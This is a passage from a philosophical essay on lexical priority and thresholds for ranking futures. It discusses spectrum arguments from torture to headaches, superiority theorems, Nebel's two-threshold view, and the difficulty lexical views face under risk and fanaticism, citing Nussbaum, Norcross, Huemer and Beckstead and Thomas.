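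### Applying the list to a far future

Nussbaum wrote for citizens of present-day states, and she limits the equal entitlements she defends to people who have human parents and are capable of at least some active striving. If her theory were applied unchanged to a future with digital minds, a civilisation could own billions of them as property and still meet all ten minimums for everyone the theory covers.

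Several items also assume a human body and a human lifespan. It is unclear what a life of normal length would be for a mind that someone can pause, copy or restore from a backup, and such a mind needs electricity rather than food. Other items could conflict, because giving self-copying minds both reproductive freedom and an equal vote could produce the fast-growing digital majority that Forethought describes.

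Poverty indicators have a different problem, since their cutoffs are too low to rule out some very bad futures. The global index counts a household as deprived in schooling if no member who is old enough has completed six years of school. This cutoff identifies acute deprivation today, but almost any rich, technologically advanced future would meet it.

Nussbaum's general approach adapts better to nonhuman minds than its details do. She prefers the term "capabilities" to "human development" partly because she also wants a theory of justice for other animals, and she thinks the headings of her list are a reasonable place to start. She also denies that values follow from human nature, so discovering a different kind of mind wouldn't undermine her method. Practical reason, affiliation and control over one's environment could all matter to a digital mind that had interests.

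The focus on opportunities is especially useful here. Sen criticised measures based on satisfaction because women who live as second-class citizens often adjust their preferences to their situation. A company might go further and design a digital mind to be content with servitude. The mind would report being satisfied, but we could still see that it was unable to leave by assessing its opportunities. Nussbaum's claims about human dignity don't establish that being able to leave matters for a mind that never wants to, so we would need a further argument for that.

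Nussbaum treats the list as open to revision and keeps its items abstract so that different societies can specify them. This makes the list easier to adapt to a distant future but makes it harder to estimate how many futures would meet every minimum, because nobody yet knows how many minimums the final list would contain. Most of the present list still makes sense for future humans. Greater wealth would probably make nourishment, shelter and schooling easy to provide, but it wouldn't by itself give people a say in their government or protect them from humiliation.

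## Can a series of small steps defeat lexical priority?

Nussbaum refuses to trade one capability for another because they differ in kind. But many goods and bads differ only in degree, and a chain of small differences can lead from a terrible harm to a trivial one. Several philosophers have used such chains to argue against lexical priority, in what are called continuum, spectrum or sequence arguments. If enough torture is worse than any number of mild headaches, they argue, then somewhere in between, enough of one pain must be worse than any amount of a slightly milder one.

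### From torture to headaches

Suffering could be ranked on a scale from 100, for torture, to 1, for a mild headache, with levels so close that people can barely tell neighbouring ones apart. Most people think it would be worse for ten people to spend a year at level 99 than for one person to spend a year at level 100, and worse again for a hundred people to spend a year at level 98. After 99 steps of this kind, 10⁹⁹ people have a mild headache for a year. If every step makes things worse, the headaches are worse than the torture.

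The argument has three premises:

1. For any number of people at one level of pain, some larger number at the next level down would be worse.
2. A finite number of steps leads from torture to a mild headache.
3. "Worse than" is transitive, so the steps can be chained together.

The factor of ten doesn't matter, because the first premise only requires that some number be large enough. Anyone who thinks a year of torture is worse than any number of headaches has to reject at least one premise.

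Stuart Rachels devised an early version of this argument, about the length and intensity of pain, and Larry Temkin developed it. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes a passage in which Temkin compares two years of excruciating torture with a hangnail that lasts for a whole life, however long. Rachels and Temkin kept the first premise and the conviction that the torture is worse, and concluded that "better than" is not transitive.

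Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, draws the opposite conclusion. His sequence runs from one death through mutilations, broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. He finds the steps and transitivity more plausible than the claim that a death is worse than any number of headaches, so he gives up that claim. He adds that raising a speed limit is sometimes reasonable, even though a few more people die so that many can have a little more convenience. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, also accepts that enough tiny harms outweigh torture.

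Norcross thinks our intuitions about such enormous numbers are unreliable. As Knutsson reports, Derek Parfit replied that people can understand the belief that no number would be enough, even if they can't picture the numbers. The later steps of the argument also compare unimaginable numbers of people, so distrusting such intuitions in general weakens the first premise too.

### Where the priority has to begin

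Jesper Ryberg argued in 2002 that if the first item in a sequence has absolute priority over the last, then some item must have the same priority over its neighbour. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities*, show that this holds for weak superiority but not for strong superiority. In their example, the first units of three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each extra unit of a good adds half as much as the one before.

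| | One unit | Two units | Three units | Any number stays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top good | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Middle good | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Bottom good | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One unit of the top good is worth 5, and any number of bottom units is worth less than 4 in total, so the top good is strongly superior to the bottom one. But three middle units are better than one top unit, and three bottom units are better than one middle unit, so neither the top nor the middle good is strongly superior to the next one down.

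The example works only because the value of an extra unit depends on how many units are already there. The independence axiom rules this out. It requires that if one thing is at least as good as another, replacing the second with the first never makes a larger whole worse. Three bottom units are better than one middle unit, so independence would make nine bottom units at least as good as three middle ones, and therefore better than one top unit. But in the example, nine bottom units are worth just under 4. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that, given independence, if the top item in a sequence is strongly superior to the bottom one, at least one item must be strongly superior to the next one down.

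Even without independence, at least one step must involve weak superiority. In the example, both steps do, because two top units are better than any number of middle units, and two middle units are better than any number of bottom units.

Suppose that A is weakly superior to C, meaning that some number m of As is better than any number of Cs, and put B between them. If A is not weakly superior to B, then some number of Bs is at least as good as m As. By transitivity, that number of Bs is better than any number of Cs, so B is weakly superior to C. Repeating this reasoning in a longer sequence shows that some item must be weakly superior to the next, at the latest in the last pair. The proof assumes that any two amounts are comparable.

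Applied to pain, the theorem means that if some number of tortured people is worse than any number of people with headaches, there is a level of pain, perhaps 57, where some number of sufferers is worse than any number at level 56. According to Knutsson, Arrhenius finds this implausible, while Rabinowicz isn't worried by it. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius (2015) presents the result as a dilemma: either superiority doesn't exist, or it isn't the radical difference in value that people take it to be.

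The second option is easier to accept if extra units lose value. Suppose the first units of two goods are worth 100 and 99, and each extra unit again adds half as much as the last. Seven units of the better good are worth about 198.4, while no number of units of the other reaches 198. The better good is weakly superior, yet even unlimited amounts of the two differ in value by only 2. If extra units keep their full value, as they seem to when each case of pain happens to a different person, a break between levels 57 and 56 is much harder to believe.

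### Accepting a break or giving up transitivity

Someone who accepts a sharp break should be able to say where it is. Norcross considers putting it just after death, and points out that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Justin Klocksiem, whom Knutsson quotes, puts it where discomfort becomes genuine pain. A mosquito bite is only discomfort, while a skinned knee and a broken bone are both pain. This is a more natural place for a break, but if it is the only one, enough skinned knees can still outweigh torture.

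A comment on *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* defends sharp breaks by analogy with physics, where a single gamma ray can displace an electron but a trillion low-frequency radio waves can't. But physicists can explain that threshold, and a defender of a threshold for pain needs an explanation too.

Knutsson describes Erik Carlson's reply to the small-steps argument, which concerns good lives. An excellent life contains all or most of a list of goods such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and freedom. More pleasure can always slightly improve a life that contains nothing else, but it can never make that life excellent. To reach an excellent life, a new kind of good has to be added at some step, and Carlson argues that this step isn't slight. A critic could answer that some goods develop gradually, as friendship often does. Still, the reply has some force when applied to the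 dimensions of a future. Levels of pain form an obvious chain, but it is unclear what series of intermediate goods would connect freedom with happiness.

Giving up transitivity avoids the break but leaves some choices with no option that is at least as good as the others. Suppose a million broken legs are worse than one death, and ten billion headaches are worse than the broken legs, yet the death is worse than the headaches. Norcross imagines a trolley driver who has to choose among these three outcomes. Whichever the driver chooses, one of the others would have been better. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, thinks that intransitivity very likely leads to scepticism about practical reason. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, constructs sequences of good and bad experiences in which anyone who rejects transitivity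 has to rank a good thing below one that isn't good.

It is also unclear whether giving up transitivity avoids the conclusion about headaches. If some number of people at level 60 would be worse than the torture, then surely some larger number at level 59 would be too. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that some number of headaches would be worse than the torture. This argument doesn't need transitivity, because it compares every outcome directly with the torture.

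*Double Threshold Prioritarianism* responds to the charge that theories with several thresholds are intransitive by distinguishing priority from betterness. It argues that these theories rank groups by who should get priority under certain conditions. That may be enough for a hospital deciding whom to treat first, but someone ranking futures needs to know which outcome is better.

### Diminishing value and incomparable outcomes

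Another response is to let each extra case count for less than the last, as in the example with values of 5, 3 and 2. The total badness of headaches then has a limit, and torture can be worse than that limit. Nebel, in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, doubts that the value of experiences diminishes in this way. He imagines a creature that feels mild pleasure, never gets bored and remembers nothing. The second half of its life seems to add as much value as the first. Diminishing value is even harder to accept across people, because the importance of curing someone's headache would depend on how many people on distant planets have headaches.

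Defenders of lexical priority can instead deny that every pair of outcomes can be ranked. Perhaps at some step the larger number of milder pains is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as bad as the smaller number of more intense ones. The chain then stops at that step, without either kind of pain taking priority over the other.

But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that a weaker kind of break remains. At some level, there must be a group of sufferers large enough that no group at the next level down, whatever its size, is worse. If a million people at level 57 are such a group, then neither a trillion nor 10⁹⁹ people at level 56 are worse. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, call the incomparability that this reply needs "radical" and consider it a significant drawback.

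Treating outcomes as incomparable may also lead to the wrong conclusion about what to do. Someone who refuses to kill an innocent person to cure a vast number of headaches probably thinks that killing is wrong and that leaving the headaches uncured is right. Norcross points out that if the outcomes are incomparable, a rule that requires choosing an option at least as good as every alternative forbids both choices, while a rule that only forbids choosing an option worse than some alternative permits both.

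Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer a milder version of this reply for the sequence of populations that leads to Parfit's repugnant conclusion. On their view, some populations in the sequence are only "almost better" than the ones before them, and "almost better" is not transitive.

### Vagueness and degrees of truth

Many people's first reaction is that the argument only seems to work because of vagueness. Someone 2.5 metres tall is clearly tall, and a millimetre never seems to make the difference between being tall and not, but it doesn't follow that someone 1.5 metres tall is tall. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that this is true of some spectrum arguments and a serious possibility for the rest.

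Suppose that pains have priority if they count as agony, and that people could reasonably draw the line between agony and lesser pain at any of the 99 steps. Wherever they draw it, the first premise fails at that step and holds at the other 98. The premise therefore holds at any given step on 98 of the 99 ways of drawing the line, which may be why it seems so hard to deny at each step, but no way of drawing the line makes it hold at all 99.

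Rachels and Parfit objected that a step in the argument about height is supposed to make no difference, while a step in a spectrum argument is supposed to make things better or worse. Thomas answers by inventing a relation in which one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has more total intensity. A pleasure that is slightly less intense but twice as long seems to outdo the original, and repeating the step leads to the absurd conclusion that a very long, barely noticeable pleasure outdoes an ecstatic one. The mistake plainly comes from the vagueness of "ecstatic", even though each step is supposed to make a difference.

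On the theory of vagueness that Thomas uses as an illustration, there is still a break wherever people draw the line, though vagueness explains why nobody can locate it. Thomas replies that the theory has the same implication for "tall", so anyone who accepts it there has no new reason to object. Handfield and Rabinowicz are less satisfied because they think the vagueness would have to be as radical as the incomparability.

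Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, tries replacing true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose it is true to degree 0.99 at every step that the new outcome is at least as bad as the one before. How far this supports the conclusion about headaches depends on what transitivity guarantees. The first column of figures below is a new calculation for the 99-step sequence. The other two summarise Knutsson's results for lexical priority, meaning here that some amount of the first pain is worse than any amount of the last.

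| A conclusion is at least as true as | Guarantee after 99 steps | If the priority is fully true | If it is true to a high degree below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the less true of its two premises | 0.99 | it is fully true at some step | it is at least as true at some step |
| the product of their degrees | 0.37 | it is fully true at some step | it can be less true at every step |
| the sum of their degrees minus 1 | 0.01 | it can be less than fully true at every step | it can be less true at every step |

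Knutsson finds the first rule implausible and thinks the product rule might be acceptable for comparing different kinds of bad. A defender of lexical priority could then avoid the argument by claiming only that the priority is true to a high degree. In one of Knutsson's models, which uses the third rule, the priority is true to degree 0.7 between the two ends of the sequence and 0.5 at each of the two steps. But claiming only 0.7 is a large concession, and Knutsson leaves open what such a number means. It is also unknown whether a longer sequence would still have an uncomfortably high degree of priority at some step.

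### Nebel's two thresholds

*Totalism Without Repugnance* gives the most developed defence of lexical priority against the small-steps argument, combining incomparability and vagueness. Nebel assigns each life a number i for important goods, such as knowledge and friendship, and a number t for trivial goods, such as mild pleasures. A population's total for each number is the sum over its members.

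A standard lexical view ranks populations by total i and uses total t only to break ties. It therefore ranks a single excellent life above any number of mediocre ones, which Nebel considers too extreme. He would like to say that enough excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, without having to say that one excellent life is.

That turns out to be impossible if all populations are comparable and people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference. Suppose that one excellent life isn't better than a million mediocre lives. Then a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life, two million are at least as good as two, and 10¹⁶ are at least as good as ten billion. So ten billion excellent lives aren't better than any number of mediocre ones, and neither is any other number of excellent lives. Nebel therefore gives up comparability. On his lexical-threshold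 view, X is at least as good as Y if and only if

(1) iX − iY > Δ, or

(2) iX ≥ iY, and either tX ≥ tY or (iX − iY)/(tY − tX) > Δ/δ.

Let Δ be 10 and δ be 1,000. An important gain of 11 then outweighs any trivial loss. An important gain of 5 outweighs trivial losses below 500, but larger losses make the two outcomes incomparable. Nebel applies the idea to a prisoner who faces years of torture. It can be permissible either to spare the prisoner a few hours of agony or to cure enough mild headaches instead. But if the choice is between sparing the prisoner a whole year of agony and curing headaches, sparing the prisoner is required, however many headaches there are.

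The view still heavily favours the important side. No gain on the trivial side makes up for a loss of even 0.001 on the important side, although a large enough gain makes the outcomes incomparable.

In a sequence from excellent lives to mediocre ones, Nebel can deny that any life is even weakly superior to the next. But he must accept that at some point in the sequence, no number of the next, slightly worse lives is better than even one life at that point. He thinks this seems absurd only because the line between excellent and mediocre lives is vague. Some object to giving a vague line so much weight, but Nebel replies that ordinary morality often does so. For example, whether someone consented freely can decide whether an act is permissible, and consent has borderline cases.

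He also argues that additive views have a similar break. If we simply add up welfare, any number of lives barely worth living is better than any number of lives barely not worth living, though the two kinds of life may differ by only a nanosecond of mild pleasure. This comparison only partly helps. On an additive view, two equally large populations on either side of the line differ very little in value, and a small benefit to other people can make up the difference. On Nebel's view, by contrast, no trivial benefit can outweigh an important loss.

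How much the view achieves depends on what makes a life good. If important goods can come in tiny amounts, a vast population whose members each have a trace of friendship could be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives, which is a new form of the repugnant conclusion. Nebel suggests that the important goods might be all-or-nothing, such as being autonomous, or might require a combination of relationships, understanding and achievement that already makes for a good life. He accepts that a hedonist who treats all pleasures and pains as commensurable can't use this defence. The view also leaves many futures unranked, so it can't always settle whether a future is mostly great. Nebel considers choices under risk the most serious problem for lexical views.

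### Why should 0.499 fail and 0.501 pass?

Minimums for a future face a similar challenge. Take futures that differ only in freedom, with scores that fall from 0.901 to 0.101 in 400 steps of 0.002. If they do well enough on everything else and the minimum for freedom is 0.5, only the step from 0.501 to 0.499 makes any difference under a pass/fail test.

Some minimums can answer the challenge because something important really does change at that level. In Frankfurt's example, a patient needs five units of medicine to survive and will die with four. Nothing comparable seems to happen to freedom at 0.5. A society might choose an exact line for convenience, as it does with the voting age. Convenience can justify using the line, but it doesn't make a future at 0.499 much worse than one at 0.501.

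An appendix to *Millian Superiorities* supports a less exact kind of minimum. John Broome and Rabinowicz extend the idea of superiority to attributes of an outcome, such as its levels of achievement or freedom, and allow the priority to depend on the starting point. Nourishment may come before entertainment when food is scarce, and after it when food is plentiful. For any fixed starting point, if the first attribute in a sequence is weakly superior to the last, some attribute in the sequence must still be weakly superior to the next. But the first can be weakly superior to the last at every starting point even if no attribute is weakly superior to the next at every starting point, because the step where the superiority appears can vary with the starting point.

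One way to blur a minimum is to treat it as vague. Suppose reasonable people could put it anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A freedom score of 0.499 then meets 49.5% of the possible minimums and a score of 0.501 meets 50.5%, so the two futures get almost the same verdict. In the toy model with five independent scores and the same vague minimum on each, about 1% of futures definitely pass because all their scores are at least 0.6. About 92% definitely fail because at least one score is below 0.4, and the other 7% are borderline. High scores on other dimensions still can't compensate for a score below 0.4, so the vague minimum keeps the ban on compensation for clear failures.

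Another way is to replace the pass mark with a steep but finite penalty:

V = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 40 · min(x₅, 0.5) + max(x₅ − 0.5, 0).

Moving the fifth score from 0.499 to 0.501 now adds only 0.041, which a modest gain in another dimension could match. But the other four dimensions can add at most 4 in total, so a future that falls more than 0.1 short of the minimum is always worse than one that meets it. Nebel's view is stricter because no trivial gain ever outweighs an important loss. It also leaves some outcomes incomparable, whereas this formula ranks every pair of futures.

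This works because no score can exceed 1, whereas the continuum argument relies on unlimited numbers. If one of the dimensions were total happiness with no upper limit, enough of it would make up for any shortfall, and defenders of the minimum would have to cap the value of happiness or return to something like Nebel's view.

A sharp line does have one practical advantage over a blurred one, since officials can't get past it by arguing for a series of small exceptions. The steep penalty also needs its own defence. At a weight of 40, a future that scores 0.39 on the fifth dimension and 1 on everything else is worse than one that scores 0.5 on the fifth and 0 on everything else. Many people would find that too harsh. At a weight of 10, only scores below 0.1 can't be compensated for by the other dimensions.

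## What does lexical priority demand when outcomes are uncertain?

If one life matters more than any number of headaches, a doctor who has to choose between a certain death and a million certain headaches should choose the headaches. But doctors usually know only that a choice might kill someone, and the lexical rule doesn't settle how much a chance of a death should count.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, describe a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody can tell whether he is endangering them on purpose. Smith and Jackson ask how likely his innocence must be for shooting him to be wrong, if killing an innocent person is always wrong. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every theory with lexical priority faces a similar question,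 and that all three natural answers are bad.

### Any risk, only certainty, or a cut-off

If any risk counts, however small, an absolute duty not to punish the innocent would stop courts from punishing anyone, because no evidence completely rules out innocence. An absolute duty to keep promises would rule out nearly everything, because almost any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten. The same problem arises when a good has priority. Derek Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse, whatever lesser benefits the change brings. With enough training and pay, anyone might produce a masterpiece, though for most people the chance is minute. Donors who held this view and tolerated no risk of missing a masterpiece would give everything to art and nothing to people whose lives are barely worth living.

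Suppose instead that the priority applies only when a violation is certain. This avoids the absurd demands, but the priority would almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain. For example, no donation is sure to produce a masterpiece, so masterpieces would never come first in practice.

A cut-off between 0 and 1 looks like a sensible compromise, but it can permit each of two acts while forbidding both together. In a post on the blog Fake Nous, Huemer sets the cut-off at a 5% chance of innocence. Above that level, punishing someone is wrong whatever good it does, while below it, large enough benefits can justify the risk. If two defendants are each 96% likely to be guilty, such benefits can justify convicting either of them. But if the cases are independent, the chance that at least one defendant is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so convicting both exceeds the limit.

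A priority for producing something good leads to the reverse problem. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 and two struggling artists who will each give up art without $10,000. Any money that doesn't go to the artists will greatly help people in poverty, in proportion to the amount. Suppose that a masterpiece outranks any amount of poverty relief once its probability reaches 10%, and that each artist has an independent 9% chance of producing one.

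| Gift | Chance of a masterpiece | Rank with a 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to each artist | 17.2% | 1st |
| $20,000 to the poor | 0% | 2nd |
| $10,000 to one artist, $10,000 to the poor | 9% | 3rd |

Considered separately, each gift to an artist is a mistake, because the poor would gain more. Yet the donor should make both.

### Two rights and two wrongs

Huemer's objection to cut-offs relies on two principles. "Two rights don't make a wrong" means that if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. "Two wrongs don't make a right" is the same principle with "appropriate" replaced by "inappropriate" throughout. Cut-offs violate the first principle in the convictions case and the second in the artists case.

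The words "whether or not" are essential. Suppose a bomb-disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both will set it off. This case doesn't refute the first principle, because cutting the red wire isn't appropriate if she also cuts the blue one. The two convictions don't interact in this way, since convicting one defendant doesn't change whether the other is guilty or how much good his punishment would do.

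A defender of the cut-off could reply that the 5% limit applies to the combined risk from everything a person does, and that the first conviction uses up most of it. A jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would then need to be about 99% sure of guilt to convict the next defendant, while a new jury could convict the same defendant at 95%. If the limit covers all juries together, no large country could have a criminal justice system. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of the original limit, 1,026 convictions would take the combined risk above 5%.

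Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual. A justice system is almost sure to punish some innocent people, but it may expose each person to only a small risk. Huemer answers with the example of a soldier who can end a war in several ways, each of which would save many more people than it killed. He could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

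A reader of Huemer's post makes a better objection, that knowing some of the people you punish are innocent differs from knowingly punishing an innocent person. Similarly, a sensible person can know that some of her beliefs are false without believing anything she knows to be false. This is a reasonable defence of a rule about individual acts, but it gives little support to a ranking of futures, since a thousand wrongful convictions are just as unjust when nobody could have identified the victims. A limit on the combined risk wouldn't help to rank futures either. In a large and long-lasting civilisation, the chance that somebody is wrongfully convicted is close to 100% on every plan, so every plan exceeds the limit.

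Huemer proposes giving up lexical priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a large but finite weight W, a probability p of a violation has weight p × W, and no cut-off is needed. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues instead that lexical theories can guide risky choices well if they borrow more from decision theory.

### Expected value in order of priority

A more precise version of zero tolerance counts every risk but gives larger risks more weight. Smith shows why the simplest way to do this, treating a death as infinitely bad, fails. A doctor can cure a patient with any of three drugs, whose chances of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The third is clearly best. But infinity times any positive probability is still infinite, so all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity and count as equally bad.

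Lexicographic expected value, which uses the ranked lists of numbers described earlier, avoids this. If H is the expected amount of the higher good and L that of the lower one, then

option A is better than option B if H(A) > H(B), or if H(A) = H(B) and L(A) > L(B).

With deaths as the first count, the drugs score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the third ranks highest. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a rule of this kind from conditions on preferences. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel 1989) discusses how such rules might explain some well-known paradoxes of choice.

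The rule is consistent, but it almost never lets the lower good affect the choice. Suppose freedom has priority over happiness, and two plans offer the following.

| | Chance of a free future | Expected happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.900000001 | 1 |
| Plan B | 0.900000000 | 1,000,000 |

If freedom has lexical priority over happiness, and Plan A's chance of freedom is one in a billion higher than Plan B's, then Plan A is better. Multiplying Plan B's happiness by a trillion wouldn't change the result.

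If freedom has lexical priority over happiness, happiness affects the choice between two plans only when their chances of securing freedom are exactly equal, which almost never happens. Suppose each plan's chance is equally likely to be any nine-decimal figure between 0.89 and 0.90. There are ten million such figures, so two plans match about once in ten million comparisons, and each further decimal place makes a match ten times rarer. The same problem arises in everyday choices. If every mile of driving carries a one-in-100-million risk of killing someone, and life has lexical priority over pleasure, nobody should drive an extra mile to a better restaurant.

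Options can still tie when the evidence is perfectly balanced. If there is no reason to think that painting a clinic green rather than blue affects anyone's risk of death, the patients' taste can decide. But even weak evidence from a single study that green walls calm people would end the tie. Lexical priority also gives people a reason to look for such evidence. If research might reveal a way to lower the risk of death, and endangers nobody, no loss of lower goods can outweigh its expected benefit.

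### Recklessness, timidity and fanaticism

Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweighs near-certain large goods in a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats fanaticism as a problem for both consequentialists and their critics, because the tiny probability may be that of an astronomically good outcome or that of breaking a very weighty moral constraint. A defender of lexical priority might therefore argue that rival views are no better off.

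Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* how hard the problem is to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting it is below one in 10²¹.

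Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Any theory has to accept one of three things:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff with that probability is better.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Intransitivity: "better than" is not transitive, as Rachels and Temkin concluded.

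Beckstead and Thomas concentrate on the first two. The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. In their example, ten billion extra years of happy life come extremely close to the limit, and a coin toss decides between those years and an hour of misery. Extending the happy life to 10⁸⁰ years would then not justify adding one second to the misery.

An upper limit on value doesn't stop a theory from favoring long shots either. In another case, the historians of a utopia can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory on which some past generation covered up a horrible history. If the theory is false, the good past has already brought value near its limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. Helping even a few people adds much more if the theory is true. An act that helps a few people only if the theory is true can therefore be better than one that helps everyone only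 if it is false.

Recklessness has its own problems. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Judged by expected value, the gamble is better than every prize it could yield, so you would swap whatever you won for another try. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected values.

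Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the reckless option. In one case, $2,000 can be spent either on bednets that will certainly save a life or on research with a minute chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Many people would choose the bednets, but Wilkinson gives such reactions little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors, for instance, are as likely to convict when a fingerprint match has a 1 in 100 chance of being false as when the chance is 1 in a million.

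Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism have to change their minds in a bizarre way. Suppose you don't prefer a particular long shot to a safe option. You are also unsure how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilisation contained, which your choice can't affect but which counts towards the total value of the world. If you are uncertain enough about that value, the long shot plus the unknown past stochastically dominates the safe option plus the same unknown past, so you should now prefer the long shot. Yet you know that if archaeologists discovered the exact figure, whatever it was, you would stop preferring it. You can avoid this by letting your ranking depend on what happened thousands of years ago, but Wilkinson finds that absurd too.

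### Where lexical views go further

Even if Wilkinson is right, lexical views need a further defence. On an unbounded additive view, a prize must grow as its probability shrinks if it is to outweigh a given sure gain. For example, if a free future is worth a million units of happiness, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is worth 0.001 units, which is less than a sure gain of 0.01 units. But if freedom has lexical priority, any chance of a free future, even one in 10¹⁰⁰, is worth more than any amount of certain happiness.

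Beckstead and Thomas describe the same attitude towards infinite payoffs as "generalized infinity obsession". People who have it always prefer a higher chance of an infinite payoff, whatever finite goods come with a lower chance. If we replace the infinite payoff with freedom, we get lexicographic expected value. Given some plausible assumptions, reckless theories also lead to this obsession once infinite payoffs are possible. An additive theorist can deny that infinite payoffs are possible (though gambles with no largest prize cause similar trouble), but a lexical theorist has the problem even when every amount is finite.

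Another of Wilkinson's arguments resembles the one about the devil's trades. It rests on the principle that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for some slight loss of probability. On lexical views, the corresponding principle for two goods is false, since no increase in happiness makes up for any loss in the chance of freedom. The argument concerns a single kind of value, so it doesn't refute lexical views. But anyone who accepts the principle for saving lives should be able to explain why it fails between freedom and happiness.

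Lexical views can be less reckless than unbounded additive ones in one respect. If a future is either free or not, someone who puts freedom first would never give up a 90% chance of it for a 1% chance of something even better, because nothing ranks above freedom. The extreme gambles they would accept all sacrifice lower goods.

### Ranking plans for the future

If one dimension of the future has lexical priority, almost every choice between plans depends on their chances of doing well on that dimension. Bostrom's maxipok rule, for example, ranks plans by their chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Other dimensions matter mainly as means to the one with priority. If freedom had priority, curing malaria would matter mainly because it might make countries more stable and so slightly improve the prospects for freedom. If a cure raised the chance of a free future by one in a billion and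 spending the same money on courts raised it by two in a billion, lexical priority would require funding the courts.

In practice, the two aims might often agree. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that even people obsessed with infinite payoffs might support much the same policies as everyone else, because a flourishing civilisation is best placed to find such payoffs if they exist. But their reasons would be strange. Their main reason not to smoke would be that living longer gives them a better chance of being alive when someone discovers how to give them infinite value. For people who put freedom first, the main reason to cure malaria would be its effect on the risk of tyranny. Nobody can estimate that effect to within one in a billion, so small revisions to very unreliable estimates could keep reversing the ranking of the plans.

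Rawls added a minimum so that his later principles would come into play once it was met. This works when outcomes are certain, but under uncertainty the chance of meeting the minimum never quite reaches 100%, so raising that chance still takes priority over the later principles. If a society's basic freedoms are 99.99% secure, a safeguard that raised this to 99.991% would take priority over everything people might do with their freedom.

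Beckstead and Thomas imagine a technologically mature civilisation that has to divide its resources between building an extremely good but finite utopia and searching for a way to achieve an infinite payoff, which is impossible. If its people were infinity-obsessed, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue even as they became more certain that it would fail. A civilisation that gave freedom lexical priority would behave similarly. After reducing the risk of tyranny to one in a billion, it would put nearly everything into reducing it to one in two billion.

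With Huemer's finite weights, reducing the risk to freedom would eventually stop taking priority over raising happiness. If freedom counted a million times as much as happiness, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, halving a one-in-a-billion risk of losing all freedom would be worth 0.0005 on the happiness scale. Any plan that raised happiness by more than that would be better.

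## Can lexical priority be repaired for risky choices?

Replacing lexical priority with a large finite weight avoids these problems, but then enough headaches can outweigh a death. Several philosophers have tried to keep the priority and still reach sensible decisions under risk. Smith's doctor, who must choose between drugs with a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 chance of killing the patient, is a good test of their proposals.

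Treating a death as infinitely bad fails this test, because it makes all three drugs equally bad. The doctor may then choose any of them, which Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, calls the Permissiveness Problem. Infinite badness also makes one death as bad as a thousand.

### Ranked components

Lee-Stronach starts with the ranked lists of numbers described earlier, counting deaths first and headaches second. A death then scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). On this scoring, the third drug is best, and two deaths, at (−2, 0), are worse than one.

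The problem arises when the next patient has only a mild headache, which the third drug would also cure. Giving the drug has a score of (−0.00000001, 0) and withholding it has a score of (0, −1), so the doctor must withhold it. The doctor would also have to leave a million headaches untreated if curing them all carried the same total risk of one death.

### Ignoring tiny risks

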